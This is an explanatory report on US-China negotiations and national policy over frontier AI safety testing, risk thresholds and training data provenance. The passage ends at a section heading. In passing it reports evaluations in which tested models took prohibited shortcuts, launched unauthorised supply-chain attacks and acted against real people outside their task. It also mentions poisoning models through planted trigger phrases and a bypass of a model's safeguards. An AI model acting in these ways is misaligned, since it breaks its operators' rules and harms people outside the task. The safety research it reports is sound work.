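# International negotiation of shared rules on frontier AI safety evaluation and training data provenance

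## Frontier models, safety tests, risk thresholds and data provenance

International negotiation over frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, concerns what governments should require of the companies that build them. The main questions are how to test a model for dangerous abilities before its release, what level of danger should oblige someone to act, and what a developer must disclose about its training data. Some national laws and company policies already address these questions, but international negotiation is newer. The United States and China, whose companies build the most advanced systems, agreed to set up a government dialogue on AI only after their leaders met in Beijing in May 2026, as Sheehan (2026) recounts in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*.

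### Frontier models

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time, so the set of frontier models changes every few months. Some laws and agreements define the boundary by the amount of computation used in training, and others by what a model can do. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) is a report from the World Internet Conference, an international body based in Beijing, with co-leads from two Chinese institutions and Cambridge. It defines frontier AI by its capabilities and sets no fixed figure for size or training computation. Its definition also includes systems built on these models, especially agents, which use tools and carry out long tasks with little supervision.

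Governments single these models out because dangerous abilities tend to appear in them first. Cyber operations are the clearest current case. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before and after release, builds simulated company networks and tests whether models can break into them. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes the hardest of these "cyber ranges" so far, with stronger security than earlier ones and no deliberately planted way in. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on every completed run without human help, while an older OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the median successful run by GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168, on a range that took AISI five months to build.

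Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) describes the limits of this result. No security team was watching the network, and a configuration mistake gave the models more internal access at the start than AISI had intended. AISI also ran the tests with OpenAI's cyber safeguards off, so a member of the public using the released model would not get the same help.

Biology is the other standard example. SecureBio, an independent evaluator, tested GPT-6.2 Astra on difficult virology questions before its release. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) gives a score of about 61%, against an expert baseline of 21.6%. The score measures knowledge, which is only part of what it takes to make a pathogen, but lack of expertise used to be one of the obstacles.

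Officials in rival countries have reached similar conclusions. In June 2026 the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned that frontier AI could transform cyber operations within months. Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, notes that the Chinese Communist Party's top intelligence official has expressed comparable concern. He adds that, as of September, nobody had yet observed a rise in cyberattacks to match the record number of software fixes.

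Another reason to watch the frontier is that many people may soon be able to do what only a few companies can do today. They would do it with open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters so that anyone can run or alter them. AISI found that leading open-weight models are four to seven months behind closed ones in cyber ability, down from six to ten months for most of 2025, according to The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*. AISI cautions that this gap does not predict how soon open models will match the larger jumps of spring 2026. But if the lag holds even roughly, a government that learns of a new danger at the frontier has months to prepare.

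Some AI harms, such as voice-cloning fraud, do not require a frontier model. The World Internet Conference ranks crime and false information among the most pressing present risks, and observes that tools, permissions and specialised abilities affect risk, as does model size. Rules that cover only frontier models leave many of these risks unaddressed.

### One safety evaluation, from threat to judgement

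A safety evaluation is a structured test of whether a model can do, or tends to do, something dangerous. One example is AISI's test of Claude Mythos Preview, a model that the American company Anthropic announced in April 2026.

Testers begin with threat modelling, which the Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) describes as a systematic attempt to anticipate who might use frontier AI to cause harm, and how. In this case, the threat was an attacker who already had a foothold in a company's network and handed the rest of the attack to an AI agent.

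The next step is to choose a set of tasks that stands in for the threat. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* covers two kinds. In "capture the flag" exercises, a model must exploit a weakness in a target system to retrieve a hidden string, which tests one skill at a time. Real attacks chain many skills, so AISI also built a cyber range called The Last Ones, which has 32 steps from first reconnaissance to control of the whole network. AISI estimates that the sequence would take a human 20 hours.

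Testers then try to get the model's best performance, a process called elicitation. It can involve better prompts, tools, repeated attempts or extra training. AISI gave Mythos Preview explicit instructions and network access, and allowed it ten attempts of up to 100 million tokens each (tokens are the fragments of text that models read and write). *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, a comparison of seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026, found that each tenfold increase in computation per attempt improved performance by roughly the same amount, and the researchers saw no plateau.

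A low score is therefore hard to interpret, because the model may lack the ability or the testers may have stopped too soon. AISI acknowledged that more time, more tokens or different prompting might have turned GPT-5.6 Sol's failures on Zero Energy into successes.

Elicitation also depends on the access a developer gives evaluators. When a model refuses a dangerous request, evaluators learn little about whether it could have fulfilled it. SecureBio therefore worked with several versions of GPT-6.2 Astra, including an unreleased one without biological safeguards, and excluded refused questions from its knowledge scores. It measured refusals separately. With the external filters off, an early version refused only 2.1% of requests to help evade the screening that DNA-synthesis companies apply to orders. OpenAI then supplied an updated version that refused all of them. Versions with the full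 production safeguards had refused these requests throughout. SecureBio first received access on 26 October and delivered its final report on 13 November, four days before the public release.

Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 of the 32 steps, while the next best model averaged 16. The average score measures how far a model usually gets, but an attacker who can try again needs the model to succeed only occasionally.

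Finally, someone has to interpret the score. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack "small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" once someone had gained access to the network. AISI declined to say whether the model could defeat good defences, because the range had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. Mythos Preview did not complete a second range that simulated industrial equipment, but AISI cautioned that this revealed little about the model's skill with industrial systems because it got stuck on the ordinary office-network part.

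Such judgements go out of date quickly. In May 2026 AISI tested a newer version of the same model, which completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and the industrial range in three of ten. A result therefore applies only to the version tested, which a product name alone does not identify. The World Internet Conference's report, published in November, still described frontier models as unable to complete a whole attack alone against well-defended targets, and cited an OpenAI document from July. The Zero Energy result came out on 1 December. The July evidence no longer settles whether models can complete such an attack, although it is debatable whether a network without live defenders counts as well defended.

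### What a model can do and what it tends to do

The tests described so far measure capability, or what a model can do when somebody pushes it. Others measure whether it tends to act harmfully when nobody has asked it to. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document released with that model, covers the two in separate chapters. The chapter on alignment includes topics such as whether the model obeys restrictions and whether it deceives users, and a later chapter is about dangerous capabilities.

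Results of the second sort are usually rates. AISI checked how often five models from OpenAI and Anthropic broke the explicit rules of cybersecurity exercises, for instance by taking a prohibited shortcut to the answer. All five broke the rules, at rates between 7.8% and 14.1% of runs, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. In September 2026 AISI reported that, in simulations, GPT-6 Astra attacked software supply chains without authorisation more often than earlier OpenAI models had.

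Testers measure capabilities and tendencies differently. For capabilities, they try to get the strongest performance they can from the model, because a determined attacker will do the same. They avoid pushing the model when measuring tendencies because they want to see its ordinary behaviour, and a model that recognises a test may behave differently in it. A good score on one kind of test does not show that the model would do well on the other. A very able model may be reliably obedient, in which case the worry is the person giving the orders, while a less able model may be prone to overstep.

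### Compute and capability thresholds

A risk threshold is a level of danger, or of a proxy for danger, at which a rule requires some action, such as a report to a regulator, stronger safeguards or a delay in release.

A compute threshold is expressed as the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used in training. A developer can estimate that number before training begins, which makes it a convenient trigger, but it is only an indirect measure of how dangerous the model is.

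A capability threshold is defined by something the model can do, such as giving real help in making a biological weapon. This is closer to what governments care about, but the rule then depends on how reliably evaluations can detect that capability.

Companies already apply capability thresholds to their own models. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) lists separate evaluations for two levels of biological capability, "High" and "Critical". In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra became the first model that OpenAI rated Critical for cybersecurity. InfoQ's *GPT-6 Astra Is the First Model OpenAI Classifies as Critical for Cybersecurity* (2026) reported that the rating followed expert-led testing in which the model found unknown flaws in a browser and in the core of an operating system and built working exploits for them. One criterion for the rating is the ability to devise and carry out a new attack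 on a hardened target when given only a high-level goal, and AISI considers the Zero Energy runs to support the rating. The Critical rating did not prevent OpenAI from releasing GPT-6.2 Astra at the same level, but it did lead to tighter safeguards and extra vetting for users who want fuller access. Another company, or a government, could attach a different consequence to the same finding.

### Training data provenance

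Training data provenance is the record of where a model's training data came from, under what rights the developer obtained it, and how the developer processed it. People ask for this record for three reasons, and a record that serves one may be useless for the others.

Rights are the most familiar reason for recording data provenance. Writers, artists, publishers and people whose personal details appear online want to know whether a developer used their material and on what terms. To be useful to them, a record must name sources and licences in enough detail for owners to recognise their own work, and it must be public or at least open to those owners.

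Another purpose of provenance records is to protect developers against copying. Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. Companies routinely do this with their own models to make a small one that performs nearly as well as a large one. Developers object when a rival sends their model many questions and trains on the answers, because the rival gains part of the model's ability without paying for the research. The copy may also lack the original's safeguards, which makes this a safety concern as well as a commercial one. A list of websites and books would not reveal such copying, so the record needs to identify text that came from another company's model, who obtained it and how. Even an honest developer may struggle to give a complete answer, because so much text on the open web now comes from AI models.

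Safety requires different information about training data. A regulator may want to know whether the developer removed inherently hazardous data, such as detailed laboratory methods for enhancing a virus, before training. Someone may also plant documents where a developer is likely to collect them, so that the finished model responds harmfully to a particular phrase. To trace such tampering, an inspector needs the data's processing history, including who could alter the files and when. Publishing all of this information would be unwise because a precise index of hazardous material would help people find it.

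Two governments can both support "data transparency" when one may be concerned about authors and the other about a foreign competitor. Few states have established ways to handle any of this. The World Internet Conference assessed 24 countries and found that fewer than 30% had relatively stable arrangements in a broad category that combines data governance, supply-chain security and oversight of open-source AI.

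### The ladder of possible agreements

States can cooperate on these matters without signing a treaty. Their options can be roughly ranked, with each higher level generally requiring a government to reveal more or give up more freedom of action.

| Agreement | What it binds a state to do |
|---|---|
| Regular talks | Send officials to meet at intervals and explain their approach. Nothing at home has to change. |
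| Exchange of methods | Share ways of testing, such as threat models, task designs and scoring rules, while keeping models and results private. |
| Notification of incidents | Warn the other side of serious AI incidents through a standing contact, under agreed criteria. |
| Joint testing | Run evaluations together with foreign testers, under controlled conditions, and compare results. |
| Mutual recognition | Accept test results produced under another government's supervision. |
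| Common thresholds | Take agreed action at home when a model reaches an agreed level. |
| Verified treaty | Keep legally binding limits and let others check compliance. |

Governments need not follow this order. Two governments that share no testing methods can still agree to warn each other in an emergency, and the United States and China agreed in September 2026 to set up a direct line for such warnings.

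Events that summer show what the line might be used to report. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes a cyber evaluation in which AI agents with internet access took sustained action against real people outside their task. AISI paused its riskiest tests until it had tightened its controls. Martin adds that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta also reached real systems during security evaluations. A foreign government that detected such an intrusion without an explanation might well mistake it for a deliberate attack. For a notification agreement to work, the parties have to agree on what counts as serious and how soon a warning is due, so the World Internet Conference proposes escalation criteria and response deadlines alongside the contact points. Only around a quarter of the countries it assessed had stable arrangements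 for reporting incidents and near misses.

On testing, the same report recommends starting with exchanges of methods and joint evaluations, and exploring mutual recognition gradually. Moving from joint tests to mutual recognition is a larger step than it looks, because a government that could watch the work in a joint test would have to rely on work it did not see, including the other side's choice of model version and how hard its testers pushed the model.

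Even less ambitious forms of cooperation carry some risk. Sheehan points out that working out how to test for a dangerous ability can come close to working out how to build it, so he favors sharing techniques that add much more safety than capability. He regards binding agreements between the United States and China as a bonus rather than the immediate goal.

The most demanding agreements depend on verification, which lets one party check that another is complying. The World Internet Conference report distinguishes three levels: inspectors can review a developer's commitments and compliance records, test the model's behavior, or use technical methods such as privacy-preserving audits and hardware that attests to what it has been running. The report lists these technical methods only as something to explore.

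## What the United States and China have agreed, 2024 to 2026

The agreements between the United States and China are near the bottom of that ladder. The two governments have agreed to talk regularly about AI and to warn each other of serious incidents, and have made promises about human control of weapons. They have usually announced these results in separate statements, and some appear in only one side's account.

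### Geneva and Lima, 2024

American and Chinese officials held their first talks devoted to AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Joe Biden, then the US president, and Xi Jinping had agreed to the talks at a summit in California six months earlier. The White House National Security Council and the State Department jointly led the American side, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. China's foreign ministry led the Chinese side, with support from the agencies responsible for science, economic planning, the internet and industry. Geopolitechs argues that China treated the meeting as one way to steady the relationship, much as it had treated climate talks, while the United States wanted a specialised channel for managing security risks.

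The meeting produced no joint statement. In their separate accounts, the Americans raised China's misuse of AI and the Chinese objected to American restrictions on their industry. Neither side announced anything about testing models, risk thresholds or training data, and no second round followed. A single meeting falls just short of the lowest level of the ladder, which is regular talks.

Biden and Xi made a more specific commitment in Lima on 16 November 2024, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. They affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments reported this. The commitment covers only that decision, so each side can still use AI in early-warning systems or to advise the person who decides. It includes no way to check compliance.

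Sun Chenghao, a researcher at Tsinghua University in Beijing, has proposed building on it. *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, a newsletter article from May 2026, summarises Sun's view that a total ban on AI in nuclear command systems is unrealistic. Sun wants the two countries to agree on red lines and detailed ways to assess risk, then bring in other nuclear powers such as Britain, France and Russia.

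The Lima statement does not fit neatly on the ladder. A shared rule of conduct sounds like a high level of cooperation, but this one is not legally binding, applies to AI of any capability, and requires nothing of the companies that build frontier models.

### Beijing, May 2026

The governments did not formally discuss AI risks again for two years. Donald Trump, who had returned to the presidency in January 2025, visited Beijing on 13–15 May 2026, and he and Xi Jinping agreed that their governments should resume talks.

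The first official American summary of the Beijing summit, the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) dated 17 May, does not mention AI. It covers aircraft, beef, soybeans, rare earths and two new boards for trade and investment. The Chinese government confirmed the agreement on AI two days later, when a journalist asked about it. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesperson, said the leaders had held constructive exchanges on AI and agreed to hold a dialogue between the two governments.

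Guo announced only an agreement to talk, and the White House's list of deals includes no AI pact. Even so, some websites have since described the May result as a signed pact.

Guo did not give an agenda either. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said the coming talks on "AI protocols" would aim to stop powerful models from spreading to non-state actors such as terrorist groups, and called the talks one of the summit's three most important achievements. Before the summit, China's ambassador in Washington, Xie Feng, had spoken more broadly of a "race to the top" on safety. The Chinese government did not publicly adopt Bessent's aim.

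Bessent expected the talks to start within four to eight weeks, which meant mid-July at the latest. In late July the governments were still preparing. Quartz (2026) reported that they had not settled the attendees, venue or agenda, and that China was still deciding which ministries to send. China wanted technical rather than political discussions. The meeting was expected before Xi's visit to Washington on 24 September and would be the first US–China dialogue on AI under Trump, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026).

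### The September consultations

The officials who discussed AI that September were economic negotiators. Bessent met He Lifeng, the Chinese vice premier who handles trade with the United States, in New York on 20 September. While preparing for the leaders' summit later that week, they talked about a communication channel for AI concerns, according to eNCA's *US seeks 'AI dialogue' with China* (2026), an AFP report.

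The Chinese account, China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), also places AI within the economic and trade consultations and describes the exchanges as "candid, in-depth and constructive." In Geneva, by contrast, diplomats and security officials had led a meeting solely about AI.

*US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that the American side arrived with a proposal for an alert system for AI incidents that amounted to national security threats. The two sides made no agreement public during the consultations, and their leaders announced the result at the end of the week.

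### The Washington summit

Xi made a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September. The White House published the results in its *Fact Sheet* (2026) on 25 September, and China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026) the next day. AI is the seventh of the eight items on the Chinese list.

ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reprints both governments' passages on AI. Each passage is three sentences long, and the two are nearly identical except for the name of the technology.

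| | White House | Chinese government |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Status | The two countries "established" it | The two sides "agree on the establishment" of it |
| Purpose | To exchange views on the "risks and benefits" of SI | To exchange views on the "risks and benefits" of AI |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
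| Incident channel | Agreed, for "SI incidents" | Agreed, for "AI incidents" |

Trump dislikes the term "artificial intelligence" and prefers "super intelligence". The White House announced that both leaders had agreed to use his term, but a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson said only that China "attaches importance to the U.S. position and respects the U.S. formulation", according to ChinaTechNews.com's *Beijing Respects U.S. Move to Rebrand Artificial Intelligence as 'Super Intelligence'* (2026). On the same day, the ministry used "AI" throughout its own list of results.

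The Trump administration uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general, so for now the difference is mostly one of style. It could cause problems in a more detailed agreement, because many researchers reserve "superintelligence" for systems far more capable than people. A rule written for those systems would not obviously cover the models that companies sell today.

Both governments refer to the "next" exchange of a dialogue they had only just created, so they seem to count the September consultations as the first. The American wording, "by" November, differs only slightly from the Chinese "in" November, but it would also allow an earlier meeting.

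Neither passage mentions risk thresholds, training data or safety evaluations, and nor does the rest of the Chinese list. The American proposal covered incidents that threaten national security, but the published wording drops that condition and does not replace it with a definition. Berkowitz (2026) notes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it is also unclear what each side would have to tell the other.

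On the ladder, the dialogue is an agreement to hold regular talks, and the channel is an early form of incident notification. The governments therefore skipped the level between these two, which is the exchange of testing methods. Notification also needs a standing contact and agreed criteria, and as of September the governments had announced neither.

Before the Beijing summit, Xiao Qian, another Tsinghua researcher, had considered a sweeping framework unrealistic and suggested more modest joint projects, according to the May newsletter. These included technical exchanges on safety evaluation, joint exercises, talks about terminology and risk, and a way to communicate about incidents. By the end of September, the governments had agreed on a way to communicate about incidents and had agreed to tolerate each other's terminology.

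Both leaders supported continued dialogue. Sputnik's *白宫：中美两国元首同意将相关新兴技术称为“超级智能* (2026), a Chinese-language report from the Russian state news agency, reports Xi as saying that the two countries could exchange views on AI's risks and benefits and jointly prevent its misuse. Trump called for dialogue and closer cooperation. His science adviser, Michael Kratsios, wrote soon afterwards that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance".

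According to the Chinese list, the two militaries will also conclude a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention "as soon as possible". The memorandum is separate from the AI channel, and the text does not cover how the two would work together. This matters in practice because an AI agent's intrusion into a military network could involve both.

The Associated Press judged that the summit had produced no major breakthroughs (*China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, ABC News, 2026). It also quoted Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, who saw the working-level contacts as an attempt to make stability between the countries less dependent on the two leaders. For AI, that depends on whether officials meet and whether each side responds when the other uses the channel.

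### Shenzhen, November 2026

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November in Shenzhen, where China was hosting the Asia-Pacific leaders' summit. Accounts of this meeting are harder to reconcile, partly because some describe what American officials hoped would happen and others describe what those officials said had happened.

In a speech to the National Committee on US–China Relations in New York on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times. He also expected them to discuss how to keep human judgement in command of the technology. An exchange of testing practices would add a step missing from the September agreement, and his remarks are the closest either government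 has come to putting safety evaluation on the agenda.

There is no sign that the exchange of testing practices took place. The Chinese Embassy in Sierra Leone posted China's official account, *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026), in English on the day of the meeting. It records Xi's call for the two countries to strengthen communication, prevent AI's security risks and keep AI "always under human control", but does not mention testing models. Reuters' account of the interview in which Bessent described the trip's achievements does not mention such an exchange either.

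The Straits Times reported that Trump had said in September he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead. In the Chinese account of the Shenzhen meeting, he only lists "super intelligence" with farm products and energy as areas for more cooperation. The Chinese original, *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* (Yang and Wang, 2026), keeps the September compromise on vocabulary by using the Chinese term for "super intelligence" in Trump's remarks and the ordinary term for AI in Xi's.

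Bessent made the most substantial claim about Shenzhen a day later, telling CNBC on 20 November that Trump and Xi had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), another Reuters report, is based on the interview. Bessent counted the pledge among the trip's major achievements and said that competition over AI would not affect it.

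If both governments stand by this pledge, it goes well beyond Lima, which covered only the use of nuclear weapons. But Bessent first described its scope as "any military decisions" and then said that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". A drone that picks its own target during a battle might violate the first version but not the second. Human involvement is also a weaker standard than the human control promised in Lima, since an officer who approves a machine's recommendation within seconds is still involved in the decision.

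The Chinese account of the meeting does not include the pledge. Xi's call for human control is compatible with it, but that call was about AI in general and did not mention military operations. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) points out that more than a week after the meeting, neither side had explained how the pledge would work. For now, the pledge is best treated as an American report of a spoken understanding. The Lima statement has firmer support because both governments put it in writing.

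### The November round and the Miami meeting

It is unclear whether the round of dialogue planned for November took place. Sputnik's *美财政部长：美国和中国启动新一轮人工智能对话* (2026) said in its headline that a new round had started, but it reported Bessent as saying on 10 November only that the Americans had begun work on one. A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) still described the talks as due.

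The Chinese account of Shenzhen does not mention a round of the dialogue, though He Lifeng and the foreign minister, Wang Yi, both attended the leaders' meeting. The governments may count that meeting as the promised exchange, since Bessent had said beforehand that the summit would advance the dialogue. A leaders' meeting that also had Taiwan, trade and drugs on its agenda would be a poor substitute for the technical talks China reportedly wanted in July.

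The two governments have also agreed to have an incident channel, but neither has shown that it works. According to Sputnik, Bessent said on 10 November that they were still setting it up. EconoTimes reported that public statements did not reveal who would staff it or what would happen after an alert.

Trump and Xi are due to meet for the fourth time in 2026 at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. Reuters expects them to deal with unresolved issues on import duties and the tariff truce, and its report lists no AI decision for Miami. In Shenzhen, the two sides agreed to draw up an action plan for the whole relationship. The plan could include further commitments, but the Chinese account does not specify whether it will cover AI.

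## The United States: voluntary testing and no global rules

The United States goes into the Miami meeting opposed to global rules on AI. At home, its government tests frontier models before their release, and in June 2026 it forced Anthropic to withdraw two of them for more than two weeks. The administration defends its opposition to global rules mainly by pointing to the American lead over China.

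### The case against global rules

Trump stated the position most bluntly at the United Nations on 22 September 2026, the day before Xi arrived in Washington. Xinhua's *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026) reports that he rejected any attempt to "construct a globalist scheme" to control AI. He said the United States would watch AI through the Department of Justice, which suggests prosecuting people who misuse models rather than restricting the models. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that he opposed global regulation again in Shenzhen on 19 November. He argued that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026).

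Between those two speeches, Trump rejected combining American and Chinese AI efforts. "I would rather not integrate, because we're leading by a lot," he told reporters on 26 September, the day after Xi's visit ended. *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026), an Al Jazeera report, adds that he compared warnings about AI to the "hoaxes" of climate change and Russian collusion.

The reasoning behind such remarks is that a shared rule disadvantages the leading country most. If every country had to pause once its models reached a certain level of ability, the first to get there would stop while its rivals caught up.

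In April, Bessent put the American lead at three to six months and said that "if we don't win in AI, then it's game over", according to the Fort Worth Star-Telegram's *Scott Bessent has an urgent message for all Americans*. On this view, the greatest risk is that China gets ahead, and a safety measure that causes the United States to lose its lead makes the country less safe.

Bessent also thinks the talks are possible because the United States is ahead. During the Beijing summit in May, he said he did not think China would be discussing AI with the United States if China were ahead. He wanted to build in "U.S. best practices, U.S. values" and "roll those out to the world", according to Lawder (2026) in *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*. In a June speech, *American Economic Statecraft in the 21st Century*, Bessent set out the principle that America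 would write the rules of the next economy. He warned that a nation that fails to help write them will "sooner or later answer to those that did". His example was digital money, but the principle matches his remarks on AI a month earlier. The administration is willing to see international standards spread only if they are American.

By 10 November, Bessent was emphasizing shared risks more. He told his New York audience that the need for risk management would grow as the technology advanced, and that the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to The Straits Times. He still warned against illusions about the differences between the two countries.

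A lead of three to six months is hardly "a lot", and it could support the opposite policy. If the lead gives Washington its bargaining power, Washington should settle terms before the lead shrinks. Waiting makes sense only if the lead will grow, which Bessent seems to expect. In April he said the American share of the world's AI computing power had risen from the 30s to the 50s in percent, with a target of 70 to 80% within a few years. His account of China's motives is also open to doubt. Geopolitechs interpreted the 2024 Geneva talks as an attempt by Beijing to steady the wider relationship, a motive that wouldn't depend on which country was ahead.

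### CAISI's voluntary tests

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department body formerly called the US AI Safety Institute, runs the civilian side of American testing. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Google and xAI have agreed to let CAISI evaluate advanced models, according to the Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*. CAISI can make recommendations but cannot stop a release, and all its arrangements with developers are voluntary.

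Outsiders see little of this work. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI gave the government access to major new models before and after release but did not provide for public transparency about the tests. In June 2026, administration officials reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing evaluation reports while they implemented a new executive order. Foreign governments would want to read those reports when deciding whether to trust American tests.

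CAISI's political standing is weak too. In April the White House pushed out its new head, Collin Burns, after four days because he had worked at Anthropic, which was in a dispute with the Pentagon. The Commerce Department replaced him with Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science. So the people who know most about testing have little authority over releases, which also complicates the talks with China.

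Besides CAISI, the Energy Department's nuclear security agency and the national laboratories also test models. Since April 2024, they have tested Anthropic's models in a Top Secret environment to assess how the models might help spread nuclear and radiological weapons.

### The June 2026 executive order

Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on 2 June 2026, gave the security agencies the larger role. He had planned to sign an earlier version in May, but the White House cancelled the ceremony hours before it was due to begin, after phone calls from David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, and other technology leaders. According to Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, the loudest public objection was that the order would slow American developers in the race with China. Trump said at the time that he did not want to "get in the way of that lead" (binarybreakaway, 2026, *Trump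 Administration Issues Revised AI Executive Order After Abandoned Signing*). The version he signed twelve days later cut the government's access period from 90 days to a maximum of 30.

Under the order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), agencies develop a classified benchmark of cyber abilities and choose the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic spying and code-breaking, decides whether a model qualifies after consulting other officials. A developer can ask for that decision while its model is still in development. If the model qualifies, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", whom it and the government choose together. The order does not authorise any mandatory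 licence or clearance.

This is a capability threshold, but it covers only cyber capability. A model that could help someone make a pathogen would not qualify on the cyber benchmark unless it was also good at hacking. Because the threshold is secret, other governments would struggle to adopt it.

Officials finished the detailed framework by the August deadline but declined to publish it. The Next Web reports that the benchmarks and thresholds are classified, while the framework itself is unclassified but still private. Most of what is known comes from people who attended White House briefings. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define either condition. During the review, the model has to stay in a high-security environment, with detailed logs of who uses it. Officials encouraged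 companies to submit versions as close as possible to the public release, which makes sense because results for earlier versions quickly go out of date.

Secrecy may also reduce participation. Semafor reported industry concerns that companies outside the briefings may stay out of the reviews because they know too little about them. Protect Democracy, an advocacy group, is suing to enforce its request for information about the framework (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*).

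Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, asks in *The Many Open Questions* (2026) which models the framework covers, who has access to it, and whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. A ban on sharing would end international cooperation like that of Britain's AISI, which helped test the safeguards of Anthropic's Fable 5 in the weeks before its launch. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) found it also unclear whether a foreign government could count as a trusted partner.

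### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Ten days after Trump signed the order, his administration showed that it had stronger tools than a voluntary framework. Anthropic had released two versions of the same model on 9 June. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to selected partners for cyber defence.

On 12 June the government used export controls to bar all foreign nationals from both models, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the government did not detail the security concern in its letter.

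A report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, prompted the order. They had got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) argues that this was minor, because less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that conclusion, but if it is right, everything the order denied foreigners was available to them elsewhere.

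Anthropic trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but also blocked more harmless requests. The company says CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and found both extremely strong. On 26 June the government let Mythos 5 return to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day. Anthropic promised to give the government earlier access to its most advanced models and their safeguards, and to provide staff and computing power for testing them.

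On 26 June, at the government's request, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 models to a small group of partners. The administration approved a broad launch in July. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* treats these events and the secret framework as a licensing system in all but name. Dean Ball, who worked on AI policy in Trump's White House, had predicted such a system when Trump signed the order, and said in the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) that he had been right.

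The description fits the largest American developers better than the industry as a whole. The framework excludes open models, many less advanced companies will probably fall outside it, and the order sets no penalty for staying out. But companies that have seen the government shut down a competitor's product have good reason to ask permission first.

The episode also exposed a gap in the law. Just Security argues that the administration could not lawfully impose mandatory licensing unless an existing or new statute authorized it. The administration could use export controls against a model already on sale, but these controls sort users by nationality, which has little to do with whether someone intends harm. The Asia Society suggests that the ban may have encouraged companies and governments abroad to consider Chinese open models, which the US government cannot switch off.

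### Reviewing models at home, rejecting rules abroad

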